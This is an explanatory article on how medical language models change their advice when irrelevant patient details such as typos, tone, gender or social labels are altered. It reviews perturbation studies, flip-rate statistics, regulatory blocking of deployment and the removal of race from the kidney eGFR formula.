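# Should medical AI have to give consistent advice before it is used? Irrelevant patient information, testing and regulation

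## What does it mean for medical AI to react to irrelevant patient information?

Medical AI reacts to irrelevant patient information when its advice changes because of a detail that should not affect the patient's care, such as a spelling mistake or a worried tone. The problem mostly concerns language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train a language model on very large collections of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction word after word. Companies build medical products on general-purpose models of this kind, which are called foundation models. When a patient describes a symptom, the model computes its reply from the whole message, including the spelling and small talk, and nothing marks in advance which words a doctor would ignore.

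Many patients go to a chatbot on their own. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Deciding whether to see a doctor is a form of triage, which means sorting patients by how soon they need care and where.

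Other patients come into contact with a model because their doctor or hospital uses one. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians reported using AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to help with diagnosis. Hospitals have also put AI into the patient portal, the website where patients write to their care team. In April 2026, Vanderbilt Health began rolling out an assistant that asks patients follow-up questions and helps them write their messages. DIHI (2026), the innovation institute of Duke's health system, has worked with triage nurses on a language-model tool that sorts incoming messages by intent and predicts where each should go. A patient's wording can therefore affect what happens next before any clinician has read the message.

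### One message, rewritten four ways

Suppose a patient writes this to a clinic:

> I'm a 58-year-old man. My left calf has been sore and swollen since Tuesday, two days after a ten-hour flight. The right leg is fine. Do I need to see someone?

The safe answer is yes, today. Pain and swelling in one calf soon after a long flight can come from a clot in a deep vein, and a piece of that clot can travel to the lungs and kill. A clinician would want to examine the leg and might well order an ultrasound. The rewrites below keep all of these medical facts.

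| What changes | The rewritten message |
|---|---|
| Surface form | Im a 58 year old man. My left calf has ben sore and swolen since tuesday, two days afetr a ten-hour flight.  The right leg is fine. Do i need to see someone |
| Tone | I'm so sorry to bother you, I'm really frightened and I can't stop thinking about this. I'm a 58-year-old man. My left calf has been sore and swollen since Tuesday, two days after a ten-hour flight. The right leg is fine. Please, do I need to see someone? |
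| Personal characteristic | I'm a 58-year-old woman. My left calf has been sore and swollen since Tuesday, two days after a ten-hour flight. The right leg is fine. Do I need to see someone? |
| Stray fact | I'm a 58-year-old man. My left calf has been sore and swollen since Tuesday, two days after a ten-hour flight. The right leg is fine. I rent my apartment and the lease runs out in June. Do I need to see someone? |

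Each rewrite is called a perturbation, and it changes only details of a case that are meant to be clinically irrelevant. Researchers often have a language model do the rewriting. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) instructed a small model to swap the gender in a text, "making no other changes". They also had it add hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" to create an uncertain tone, and exclamations and words like "really" and "very" to create a colorful one.

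Surface form covers spelling, spacing and punctuation. It is the easiest kind of patient information to defend as irrelevant, since a missing apostrophe has no bearing on whether a patient has a clot. But some patients make more of these errors than others. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added typing errors and extra spaces to mimic people with limited English or less aptitude for technology. If such errors worsen the advice, those people are harmed most. The medical text that developers use for training is usually much cleaner than what patients write.

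Tone is harder to change without also changing the medical content. A patient who says their calf is "sort of swollen, maybe" has arguably reported weaker evidence of swelling than one who says it is "swollen", so a rewrite that hedges the symptom may change the case itself. The anxious version in the table adds worry without changing the facts.

Personal characteristics such as gender, race or insurance are difficult to treat as irrelevant because some of them sometimes matter medically. Pregnancy and estrogen treatment both raise the risk of clots, so changing the gender of a patient with a swollen calf is more likely to matter at 30 than at 58. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded from their dataset cases that involved gendered conditions, menstruation or pregnancy. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists in advance the pairings of characteristic and medical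 task where a difference could be defensible, and excludes them from any claim of bias.

A stray fact is a statement unrelated to the patient's complaint, such as the date on a lease. Other facts about housing can be relevant, because a patient who has nowhere to live, or who lives alone up four flights of stairs, may need a different plan. Zhao and Yang (2026) ran a related but harsher test in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*. They put a false health claim before a question, labeled the claim as unsupported, and checked whether the answer changed. People can disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant, and the quality of a test depends on that judgment.

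### Flips and harmful flips

A flip is a change in the system's recommendation between the original case and its perturbed version. A change in wording alone is not a flip, so "Get that leg looked at today" and "please book a same-day visit" count as the same recommendation.

To make flips countable, researchers reduce the advice to a few yes-or-no decisions. The MedPerturb researchers used three. Can the patient manage at home? Should the patient come in to a clinic, urgent care or the emergency department? Does the patient need a medical resource such as a lab test, a scan or a referral? For the man with the swollen calf the safe answers are no, yes and yes. The flip rate is then a simple fraction:

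$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases whose recommendation changes after the rewrite}}{\text{all cases tested}}$$

This number gives every change the same weight, regardless of its effect on the patient. If the advice is "come in today" for the original message and "rest it at home" for the misspelled one, a man with a possible clot stays home. This is a harmful flip, meaning a change from a safe recommendation to one that withholds needed care or causes serious unneeded care. It is also under-triage, which means sending a patient to less care than they need.

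The opposite error is over-triage. For example, a runner with an ordinary cramp should be told to rest, but an anxious tone might change the answer to "go to the emergency department". The runner would lose an evening and some money, and somebody sicker would wait longer. The flip becomes harmful in the sense used here if the unneeded care is itself serious, such as a course of blood thinners for a clot that does not exist. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores harm separately from "overburden", its term for recommending unnecessary care, so a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

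Sometimes an irrelevant change in how a patient writes a message changes the AI's recommendation from wrong to right. The patient benefits, but this is still a warning sign because the right advice depended on how the message was typed.

### Run-to-run variation

Some flips would have happened without any rewrite because of run-to-run variation, meaning that a language model can give different answers to the same message. The model normally picks each word partly at random, favoring the likelier ones.

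Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a clinical agent, a system that works through a case in several steps, from triage to tests to prescribing. They ran sixteen invented cases ten times each without changing anything, and compared the runs in pairs. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had supplied no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its vendor predicted its rate.

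Engineers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. With temperature set to zero, the variation disappeared in three of the four models the team ran on its own machine. A model the team accessed through an outside provider still gave conflicting decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons. Temperature controls only how the system picks among likely words. The probabilities of those words can still shift slightly depending on how a provider groups users' requests on its hardware, which a tester cannot control.

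A flip rate therefore needs a correction:

$$\text{corrected flip rate} = \text{flip rate across perturbations} - \text{disagreement rate across repeats}$$

Suppose the recommendation changes in 9% of cases when a tester adds typing errors to the text, and in 4% of cases when the tester sends the same text again. The typing errors would account for the difference of five percentage points.

This subtraction can understate the effect of irrelevant information. For example, if the AI's advice on the calf-pain message is "come in" 90% of the time for the original and 80% of the time for the misspelled version, two runs of the original will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and two runs of the misspelled version 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), an average of 25%. One run of each will disagree 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), so the corrected flip rate is only one percentage point.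 But because of the typing errors, ten more in every hundred such patients get the wrong advice.

Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule for a yes-or-no recommendation. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ as the probabilities of a "yes" for the original and the rewrite, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ as the disagreement rates when each is repeated,

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{r_0 + r_1}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

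The corrected rate depends on the square of the rewrite's effect, and the square of 0.1 is only 0.01. A corrected rate near zero therefore does not prove that the detail has no influence. A better way to detect a small effect in a consistent direction is to compare how many cases moved from "come in" to "stay home" with how many moved the other way. If the rewrite had no effect, the two counts should be about equal.

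Under this rule, testers also have to repeat both versions to work out what to subtract. In the example above, repeating only the original would give 26 minus 18, or eight points. If the typing errors had moved the advice the other way, from 80% to 90%, the same method would give 26 minus 32, or minus six points, which is meaningless.

Even a sound figure of five points could mean that the advice reverses every time in 5% of cases and never in the rest, or that the chance of a "yes" shifts by about 22 percentage points in every case. Running each version several times will distinguish these possibilities.

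Some researchers reduce random variation in a model's answers by asking each question more than once. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues query each model three times and keep the majority answer. In the *Instability Floors* experiments, a vote over five runs removed only 39% of the main model's run-to-run variation. Voting also changes what is being tested, because a patient using a chatbot usually gets one answer and acts on it.

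### Why accuracy can hide flips

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of cases in which the recommendation matches the one that doctors judged correct. Accuracy can stay perfectly level while individual patients get different advice. Take 100 cases and give each one typing errors:

| | Right after the rewrite | Wrong after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 85 | 5 |
| Wrong on the original | 5 | 5 |

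The system is right in 90 cases both before and after the rewrite, so its accuracy stays at 90%. But ten patients got a different recommendation because of their typing, with five losing the right answer and five gaining it. If the five who lost it all resemble the man with the swollen calf, typing errors have kept five people at home when they needed care.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a system can also swap one wrong answer for another, which doesn't change its accuracy. Zhao and Yang found signs of this in small models. When given false health claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano changed their answers at nearly the same rate, about 19.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1-Nano losing more right answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched between wrong ones.

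A system can also be consistent without being accurate. One that sends every patient home, whether or not they have a clot, has a flip rate of zero. A consistency test, which compares recommendations across altered versions of the same cases, therefore has to be paired with a test of whether the recommendations are right.

### What it means to block deployment

Blocking deployment means keeping a system out of patient care, or out of one particular use, until it meets some condition, such as passing a consistency test. A regulator can refuse permission to sell the product, or act against it once it is on sale. A hospital can decline to buy it, switch it off, or use it to draft notes but not to sort urgent messages. The maker can hold back a release or withdraw a feature.

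The regulator's power depends on whether the product is a medical device. In the US, where the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a device is roughly a product that its maker intends for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, and software can qualify. This intended use is the purpose that the company claims for the product or reveals through its design and marketing. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) is a discussion paper that sets no policy. It notes that a foundation model generally has no medical intended use of its own, but a company that builds a diagnostic product on one may be making a device. That company is then responsible for the product's safety, even though it may know little about how the underlying model was made.

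Regulators divide their work into premarket and postmarket, meaning before and after a product may lawfully be sold. Premarket review is the natural time to block a device. The FDA suggests that postmarket monitoring may matter more than usual for language models, because their output varies and many of them keep changing after release. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices. If a patient asks about a sore calf in a general chatbot that no hospital has bought and no regulator treats as a device, only the company that runs the chatbot can block anything.

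## How much does the advice of language models change when irrelevant details change?

Rewriting a patient's message without changing its medical facts has lowered the accuracy of some language models by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others. Changing the tone has usually had a larger effect than adding typing errors or changing the patient's gender. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and mid-2025, which are old by December 2026 standards.

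### Nine rewrites of the same message

*The Medium is the Message*, a June 2025 conference paper by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, uses the widest range of rewrites. They made nine versions each of 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. A simple program produced five of the versions by adding or replacing letters at 3% of the positions in the text, scattering extra spaces and line breaks, putting everything in lower case, putting everything in capitals, or turning periods into exclamation marks. A small language model produced the other four by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, or making the patient sound dramatic. In one dramatic version, "I've developed a rash" became "Oh god, I've developed a rash".

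The researchers gave every version to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. Each model answered each version three times in free text. Another model then converted the replies into the three yes-or-no decisions described earlier, which were whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or referrals. To account for variation between runs, the researchers also gave the models the original messages again and subtracted the disagreement they found.

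After that subtraction, advice on managing at home still changed in about 7% of cases, and the increase was statistically significant for all nine rewrites. The dramatic tone had the largest effect, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by the uncertain tone at 9.8. The effect was 7.0 points for typing errors and 5.4 for capital letters. Advice on visits and tests changed less, mostly by under three points.

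Much of the change was toward less care. Across the rewrites, the share of patients whom the models switched to managing at home rose by about five percentage points. Where the researchers had doctors' answers for comparison, wrong switches of this kind rose by about four percentage points. Extra spaces had no measurable effect on advice about tests. Typing errors changed the advice in both directions but did not measurably raise the number of patients switched to managing at home.

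The researchers repeated only the original messages and not the rewrites, so some of the 7% may be extra randomness. Even that would mean a patient's advice became less dependable because of how they typed. The researchers also say that they set out to show that advice changes, and that nobody should expect a given rewrite to push it reliably in one direction.

Overall accuracy on these questions stayed level, which hid the changes in the way described earlier. In a second experiment, the team asked the same four models to name the diagnosis in 1,333 exam-style cases, presented either as a plain case description or as some form of simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. But in this experiment, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under every rewrite. Just putting the text in lower case reduced it by 6 to 8 points.

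The researchers' numbers don't really support their conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. Scores fell by 7.5 points on average with the plain descriptions and by between 6.9 and 7.6 points with the conversational formats. The difference between the two experiments is more likely due to the task, since irrelevant details can more easily change a diagnosis chosen from hundreds than a yes-or-no decision.

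### Do people change their answers too?

A doctor may also react to a frantic message, so changes in a model's advice are hard to judge without a human comparison. For the MedPerturb dataset, Gourabathina and colleagues had 36 medical students answer the same three yes-or-no questions about 800 case texts. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger Palmyra-Med also answered the questions. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and tone affected the models' answers more than the students' answers.

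That conclusion rests on a measure called mutual information:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer to the original and $b$ is the answer to the rewrite. $P(a,b)$ is how often that pair of answers occurs, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are how often each answer occurs on its own. The score is high when knowing the first answer makes the second easy to predict, and the researchers treated a high score as a sign of stability.

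But the score is also low whenever someone gives nearly every patient the same answer, because there is then very little to predict. The models told almost nobody to manage at home and recommended a test or referral for almost everybody. For example, a model that tells 2 patients in 100 to manage at home, and changes no answers after the rewrite, would score 0.14 bits. A student who tells 40 in 100 to manage at home, and changes ten of the 100 answers (five in each direction), would score 0.51 bits. The student would score higher despite being less steady. So MedPerturb does not establish whether people are more stable than models when gender and tone change.

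The students were clearly less stable than the models in one respect. The team used GPT-4 to turn 100 case descriptions into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then to summarize the conversations. With the summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often than with the originals, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. The models' average answers barely changed. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have left out symptoms, in which case the students were right to answer differently, or that models are better than people at reading machine-written text.

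### Physicians and models on the same cases

*Sense and Sensitivity*, a larger study published by Gourabathina and colleagues in September 2026, used qualified physicians instead of students. It contains 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, which include forum posts, messages from cancer patients and descriptions written for medical exams. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, gave 7,356 sets of answers covering 2,454 of the versions. Three physicians read each of these versions, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Five models gave 226,191 responses.

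The study used four kinds of rewrite: gender swapped, gender removed, an uncertain tone and a "colorful" tone. GPT-4o wrote them under stricter instructions than in the earlier studies and could add at most one or two emphatic or hedging words to a sentence. The tone rewrites cover only the forum posts and the cancer messages, where the patient is the author. Three physicians read the original of each case, and the researchers treated their majority answer as correct.

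GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original messages, slightly more often than the individual physicians, at 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.11 points when the messages had a colorful tone. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, started at 89.9% and fell by 15.91 points. Many of the changed messages differed from the originals by little more than an added "really" or "very". The share of patients who got different advice is probably larger than the fall in accuracy, because answers that changed from wrong to right would offset some that changed from right to wrong.

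Physicians' scores also fell, but by less than GPT-4o's. On the same forum posts and cancer messages, physicians lost about five points under the colorful tone, half as much as GPT-4o, and one to three points under the uncertain tone, compared with eight or nine for GPT-4o.

Part of the physicians' loss comes from the scoring. On the originals, each physician's answer counts toward the majority that serves as the correct answer, which raises their score. The rewrites are answered by different physicians, whose answers don't count toward that majority. If every physician independently gave the usual answer 90% of the time, they would score 91% on the originals and about 88% on the rewrites, even if the rewrites had no effect on them. The models' answers never count toward the majority, so their losses don't include this error, and the true gap between models and physicians is probably wider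 than the published one.

When three new physicians read the rewritten version of a case, their majority answer differed from that of the three who had read the original in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. They differed most on whether a patient could manage at home and least on whether the patient should come in. That is a lot of disagreement for supposedly identical cases. But these figures are only a rough measure of how consistent physicians are, because the study never had a second set of physicians read the unchanged originals. The effect of the rewrite therefore can't be separated from ordinary disagreement between doctors.

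The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, to check that the rewrite had not changed the medical situation. The table gives each model's accuracy on all the originals, then the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the cases they kept. For DeepSeek-R1-32B's advice on whether the patient should come in, the study's summary gives a change of −12.5, but its detailed results work out at −22.5, which also fits its stated average.

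| | Accuracy on originals | Manage at home | Come in | Test or referral | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

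The physicians' row is nearly worthless as evidence about physicians because the filter removed the cases where they wavered, but the remaining cases are a fair test of the models. GPT-4o's average of −3.6 points combines a small effect of gender (about 1.8 points) with a larger effect of tone (about 5.4). Its worst result came under the uncertain tone, when its accuracy on whether the patient should come in dropped from 96.0% to 86.6%. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost so much accuracy that their scores on clean text are a poor guide to how they would treat real patients.

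MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, hardly changed. But it was right only 74.2% of the time to begin with, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored between 83.8% and 85.5%. The researchers make a similar criticism of Llama-3.3-70B. It scored 89.7% overall but did much worse on the less common answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

A language model wrote this study's anxious and emphatic messages, and real patients may express worry differently. The study's panel had only ten physicians. The results also varied with the source of the cases. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy on managing at home fell by 2 points on the forum posts and rose by 8 on one set of structured case descriptions.

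### Which way the advice moves

In *The Medium is the Message*, the rewrites tended to make models recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. The contrast could be due to method, since models in the first paper wrote a full reply to the patient, while those in the second acted as a decision support system and had to answer yes or no. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that a model's errors will be on the cautious side.

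Two examples from Gourabathina and colleagues show the same kind of rewrite changing models' advice in opposite directions. In the first, a forum user described stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and a version rewritten to sound uncertain added a few hedges such as "might" and "possibly". All five models saw no need for a test in the original version but recommended a test or some other medical resource in the uncertain one. The physicians saw no need in either version.

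The second patient was having cancer treatment and had found swallowing painful and difficult for a week. In the uncertain version, "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", and the patient asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Adding "some" and "likely" was enough to make four of the five models, including GPT-4o, stop recommending a visit or any tests. The physicians wanted both for either version, so this is a harmful flip.

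The evidence that rewrites harm women more than men is weaker. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues found that when they added extra spaces, the models made about 7 percentage points more errors for female patients than for male patients. Advice on whether to come in also changed more for women under most rewrites. Advice on managing at home changed more for men, but the models wrongly told women to stay home more often. When the team removed all mention of gender and had the models guess it, they found similar gaps between the patients the models took for women and those they took for men.

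The female and male patients in these comparisons were different people with different complaints. The gender swap in *Sense and Sensitivity* makes it possible to check whether gender itself caused the gaps. MedGemma-27B was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men when judging whether a patient should come in. If the word "woman" had caused this, the gap should have reversed when the women were described as men. Instead, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate for the same patients, so the difference probably lay in their cases. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did show small gaps that fit an effect of gender after the swap, as they were 3.4 and 5.1 points less accurate on the same question for patients now described as women. Most of the other gaps in the study were too small to distinguish from zero.

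### Social labels and stray facts

Separate research has examined race, income and housing. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details but different social labels, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes its results.

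All nine models showed the same broad pattern, recommending urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, recommendations for a mental health assessment rose about six- to sevenfold. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled high-income than for those labeled low- or middle-income. A sixfold difference is substantial, though with 1.7 million outputs even a trivial one would be statistically significant. Some labels, most obviously homelessness, are relevant to care, but it's hard to see how income could change whether someone needs a scan.

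The effect of a given patient label varies between studies. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a July 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance influenced the answers more than education did. Qwen, one of the three, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

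A patient's education had one of the largest effects on language models' answers in *Robust or Suggestible?* (Liu, Zhang and Bala, 2025), a study of drug side effects. The researchers took 1,000 reports about cancer patients from the FDA's database of side effects and asked GPT-4o and a small medical version of Llama 3 whether each patient would have a particular side effect. Every patient had reported that side effect, so the right answer was always yes. The researchers then described the patient in one of 25 ways, for example as a homeowner or a widowed person, and gave the model the role of a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient.

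In the role of a general practitioner, GPT-4o predicted the side effect for 76.3% of patients when they were described as homeless and for 51.8% when they were described as homeowners. The medical Llama, in the role of a patient, predicted it for 73.8% of people who had not finished high school and 43.4% of those with a postgraduate degree. The models also gave reasons, and one answer attributed a college graduate's lower risk of falling to "better cognitive function and awareness".

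However, the prompt strongly encouraged such answers. It stated that the answer without any description was "Yes" and then told the model to re-evaluate "strictly based on the updated context". A model that ignored the description would have said yes every time, but both models said yes far less often. The experiment shows that these models will invent a medical use for an irrelevant detail when instructed to take it into account, but it's poor evidence of how often they would do so without that instruction.

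For *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (April 2026), Panda, Bose and Joshi invented 50 patients with 15 relevant features each, such as current diagnosis, depression score and hours of sleep. They had four models score the risk that each patient would need hospitalization. They then added facts they considered of little or no medical importance, five at a time, up to a total of 50. These included eye color, favorite season and whether the patient picks up litter, though it is debatable whether some of the others, such as whether the patient exercises, are unimportant. The audit made 44,000 runs, using eleven versions of each of the 50 patients, four prompts, four models and five repeats.

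The researchers measured how far the average score moved from where it started:

$$\Delta=\left|\,\bar r_{\text{with added facts}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\,\right|$$

Each $\bar r$ is the average of five runs. The researchers report that the biggest jump came with the first five facts, and infer that even a little irrelevant information is enough to disturb a model. But two averages of five runs will differ slightly even if nothing has changed, and $\Delta$ counts a difference in either direction as positive, so some jump at the first step was certain. To measure the effect of the added facts, the researchers would have needed a second set of runs without them.

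A better test is whether the scores keep drifting as more facts are added, since random variation alone wouldn't cause that. The paper's summary reports a significant effect across all models and prompts, but by the strict threshold the researchers set, the drift was significant in only 8 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. It was significant for GPT-4o mini under all four prompts, Llama 3.3 under three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one and Gemini 2.5 Flash under none.

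The choice of prompt also affected how stable the scores were. One prompt was neutral, one asked for formal causal logic, one stressed the human consequences, and one told the model to act as a clinical expert. Scores were least stable on average under the logical prompt and most stable under the expert one. The researchers suspect that the logical prompt reduced stability by making the models put a number on every feature. For several of the models, they consider the prompt a bigger source of instability than the added facts. A company that builds a medical product writes its own hidden instructions to the model, so a test result for the model without those instructions may not apply to the product.

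The models' explanations of their scores often gave irrelevant facts about as much weight as relevant ones. In these explanations, donating blood lowered a patient's risk score by 0.2, being bilingual lowered it by 0.5, and having a driver's license raised it by 0.5. Panda and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its score. They also report mainly whether effects were significant and seldom how large they were, so it's unclear whether any of these shifts would have changed a decision to hospitalize a patient.

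### How old are the tested models?

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues, *The Medium is the Message* | GPT-4, Llama 3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med 20B | 2023–2024 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, *MedPerturb* | GPT-4, Llama 3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med 70B | 2023–2024 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, a medical Llama 3 | 2024 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, *Sense and Sensitivity* | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma | 2024–2025 |
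| Panda and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2024–2026 |

The nine models in the emergency department study are also from before April 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, is the newest model in any of these experiments, and it drifted under one prompt out of four. The September 2026 study used models that were more than a year old when it appeared, and several of them are small enough to run on a single powerful chip. Its figure of 10 points for GPT-4o is good evidence about that model, but we can only guess whether it holds for the strongest models of late 2026.

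The closest evidence on current models comes from outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), published by a team at Google in November 2026, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The team built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, and arranged them in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the team required them to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

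Much of that fall would occur even if the changes of wording had no effect, because a model that errs at random on 3% of questions will get all four variants right only about 89% of the time ($0.97^4$). The best current models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but the exam gives little evidence that small changes of wording affect them nearly as much as they affected Qwen2.5-32B. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and these would not arise with a patient's typed message, which has no pictures.

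## Who decides which patient information is irrelevant?

In most published tests, the researchers who write the cases decide which details are irrelevant, and they don't always agree. Liu and colleagues treated a patient's employment as clinically irrelevant in their study of drug side effects. Panda and colleagues counted employment among the 15 relevant features of their psychiatric patients, along with race, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Both teams may be right about employment, since losing a job can bring on depression but is unlikely to cause a reaction to a cancer drug.

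### Relevance depends on the task

A detail is irrelevant to a task if changing it would leave the best decision for the patient the same. Let $a_T(x,d)$ be the best decision in task $T$ for a patient with the detail $d$ and the other known facts $x$. Replacing $d$ with $d'$ is then a fair perturbation only if

$$a_T(x,d)=a_T(x,d')$$

The same detail can pass this condition in one task and fail it in another:

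| Detail | Should not change the answer | May change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Treating a sprained finger | Finding the cause of pelvic pain |
| Homelessness | Diagnosing a broken ankle | Planning where the patient goes after surgery on it |
| Anxious tone | Deciding whether a mole looks cancerous | Assessing a patient's mental health |
| An old knee X-ray report | Reading a chest X-ray | Planning treatment for the knee |
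| Body weight | Diagnosing a skin rash | Choosing a dose of a blood thinner |

A broken ankle looks the same on an X-ray whether or not the patient has a home. But after surgery the patient has to keep the wound clean and stay off the leg, which is very hard for someone living on the street. A dermatologist has to examine a mole however frightened the patient sounds, while for a psychiatrist the fear may be a symptom. Panda and colleagues themselves note that nuances of language matter for diagnosis in psychiatry.

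Details that look trivial can matter for some patients. Panda and colleagues put coffee drinking on their list of facts with little or no medical importance. But caffeine can disturb sleep, and it lowers the blood level of lithium, a standard drug for bipolar disorder, the most common diagnosis among their invented patients.

Before swapping patients' genders for *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues tried to filter out cases where sex matters by removing any that contained a term such as "pregnant", "uterus" or "prostate". Their list also includes "ultrasound" and "period", so a simple word match would remove a man who had an ultrasound of his gallbladder, or anyone whose rash lasted "for a period of two weeks". The list doesn't include "pelvic" or "abdominal", so a 24-year-old woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen could stay in the study. She needs a pregnancy test because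 a pregnancy outside the womb can cause that pain and can kill her. Changing the patient to a man would change the right advice.

### How medicine dropped race from the kidney formula

Doctors' view of what is relevant can also change. Until recently, US laboratories used a patient's race when estimating how well the kidneys were working.

The standard measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The result is the estimated GFR, or eGFR. For a man with a creatinine level $C$ above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, a widely used formula from 2009 was

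$$\text{eGFR}=141\times\left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\,\text{age}}\times 1.159\ \text{(if Black)}$$

The last factor was there because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured kidney function. According to the medical news site ConsultantLive, formulas of this kind raised Black patients' results by about 16% to 18%. A 2021 replacement has no term for race. Its developers refitted the other numbers to the data, which gives

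$$\text{eGFR}=142\times\left(\frac{C}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\,\text{age}}$$

Both versions use different numbers for women, so the new formula dropped race but kept sex and age.

The effect is easiest to see in a single patient. Take a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6:

| Formula | If he is Black | If he is not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

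In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls below 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. With the same blood test, this man would qualify under the 2009 formula if his record described him as white but not if it described him as Black. Under the 2021 formula, he would qualify either way.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* examined Black patients with kidney disease. The race factor raised their eGFR by an average of 4.8 points. Without it, they reached the threshold of 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

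A task force set up by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology decided to drop race. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the task force, whose members included patients, compared 26 ways of estimating GFR over ten months and heard testimony from patients and clinicians. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria used to judge each method, including accuracy against measured GFR, the consequences for patients' care and whether laboratories could put the method into practice.

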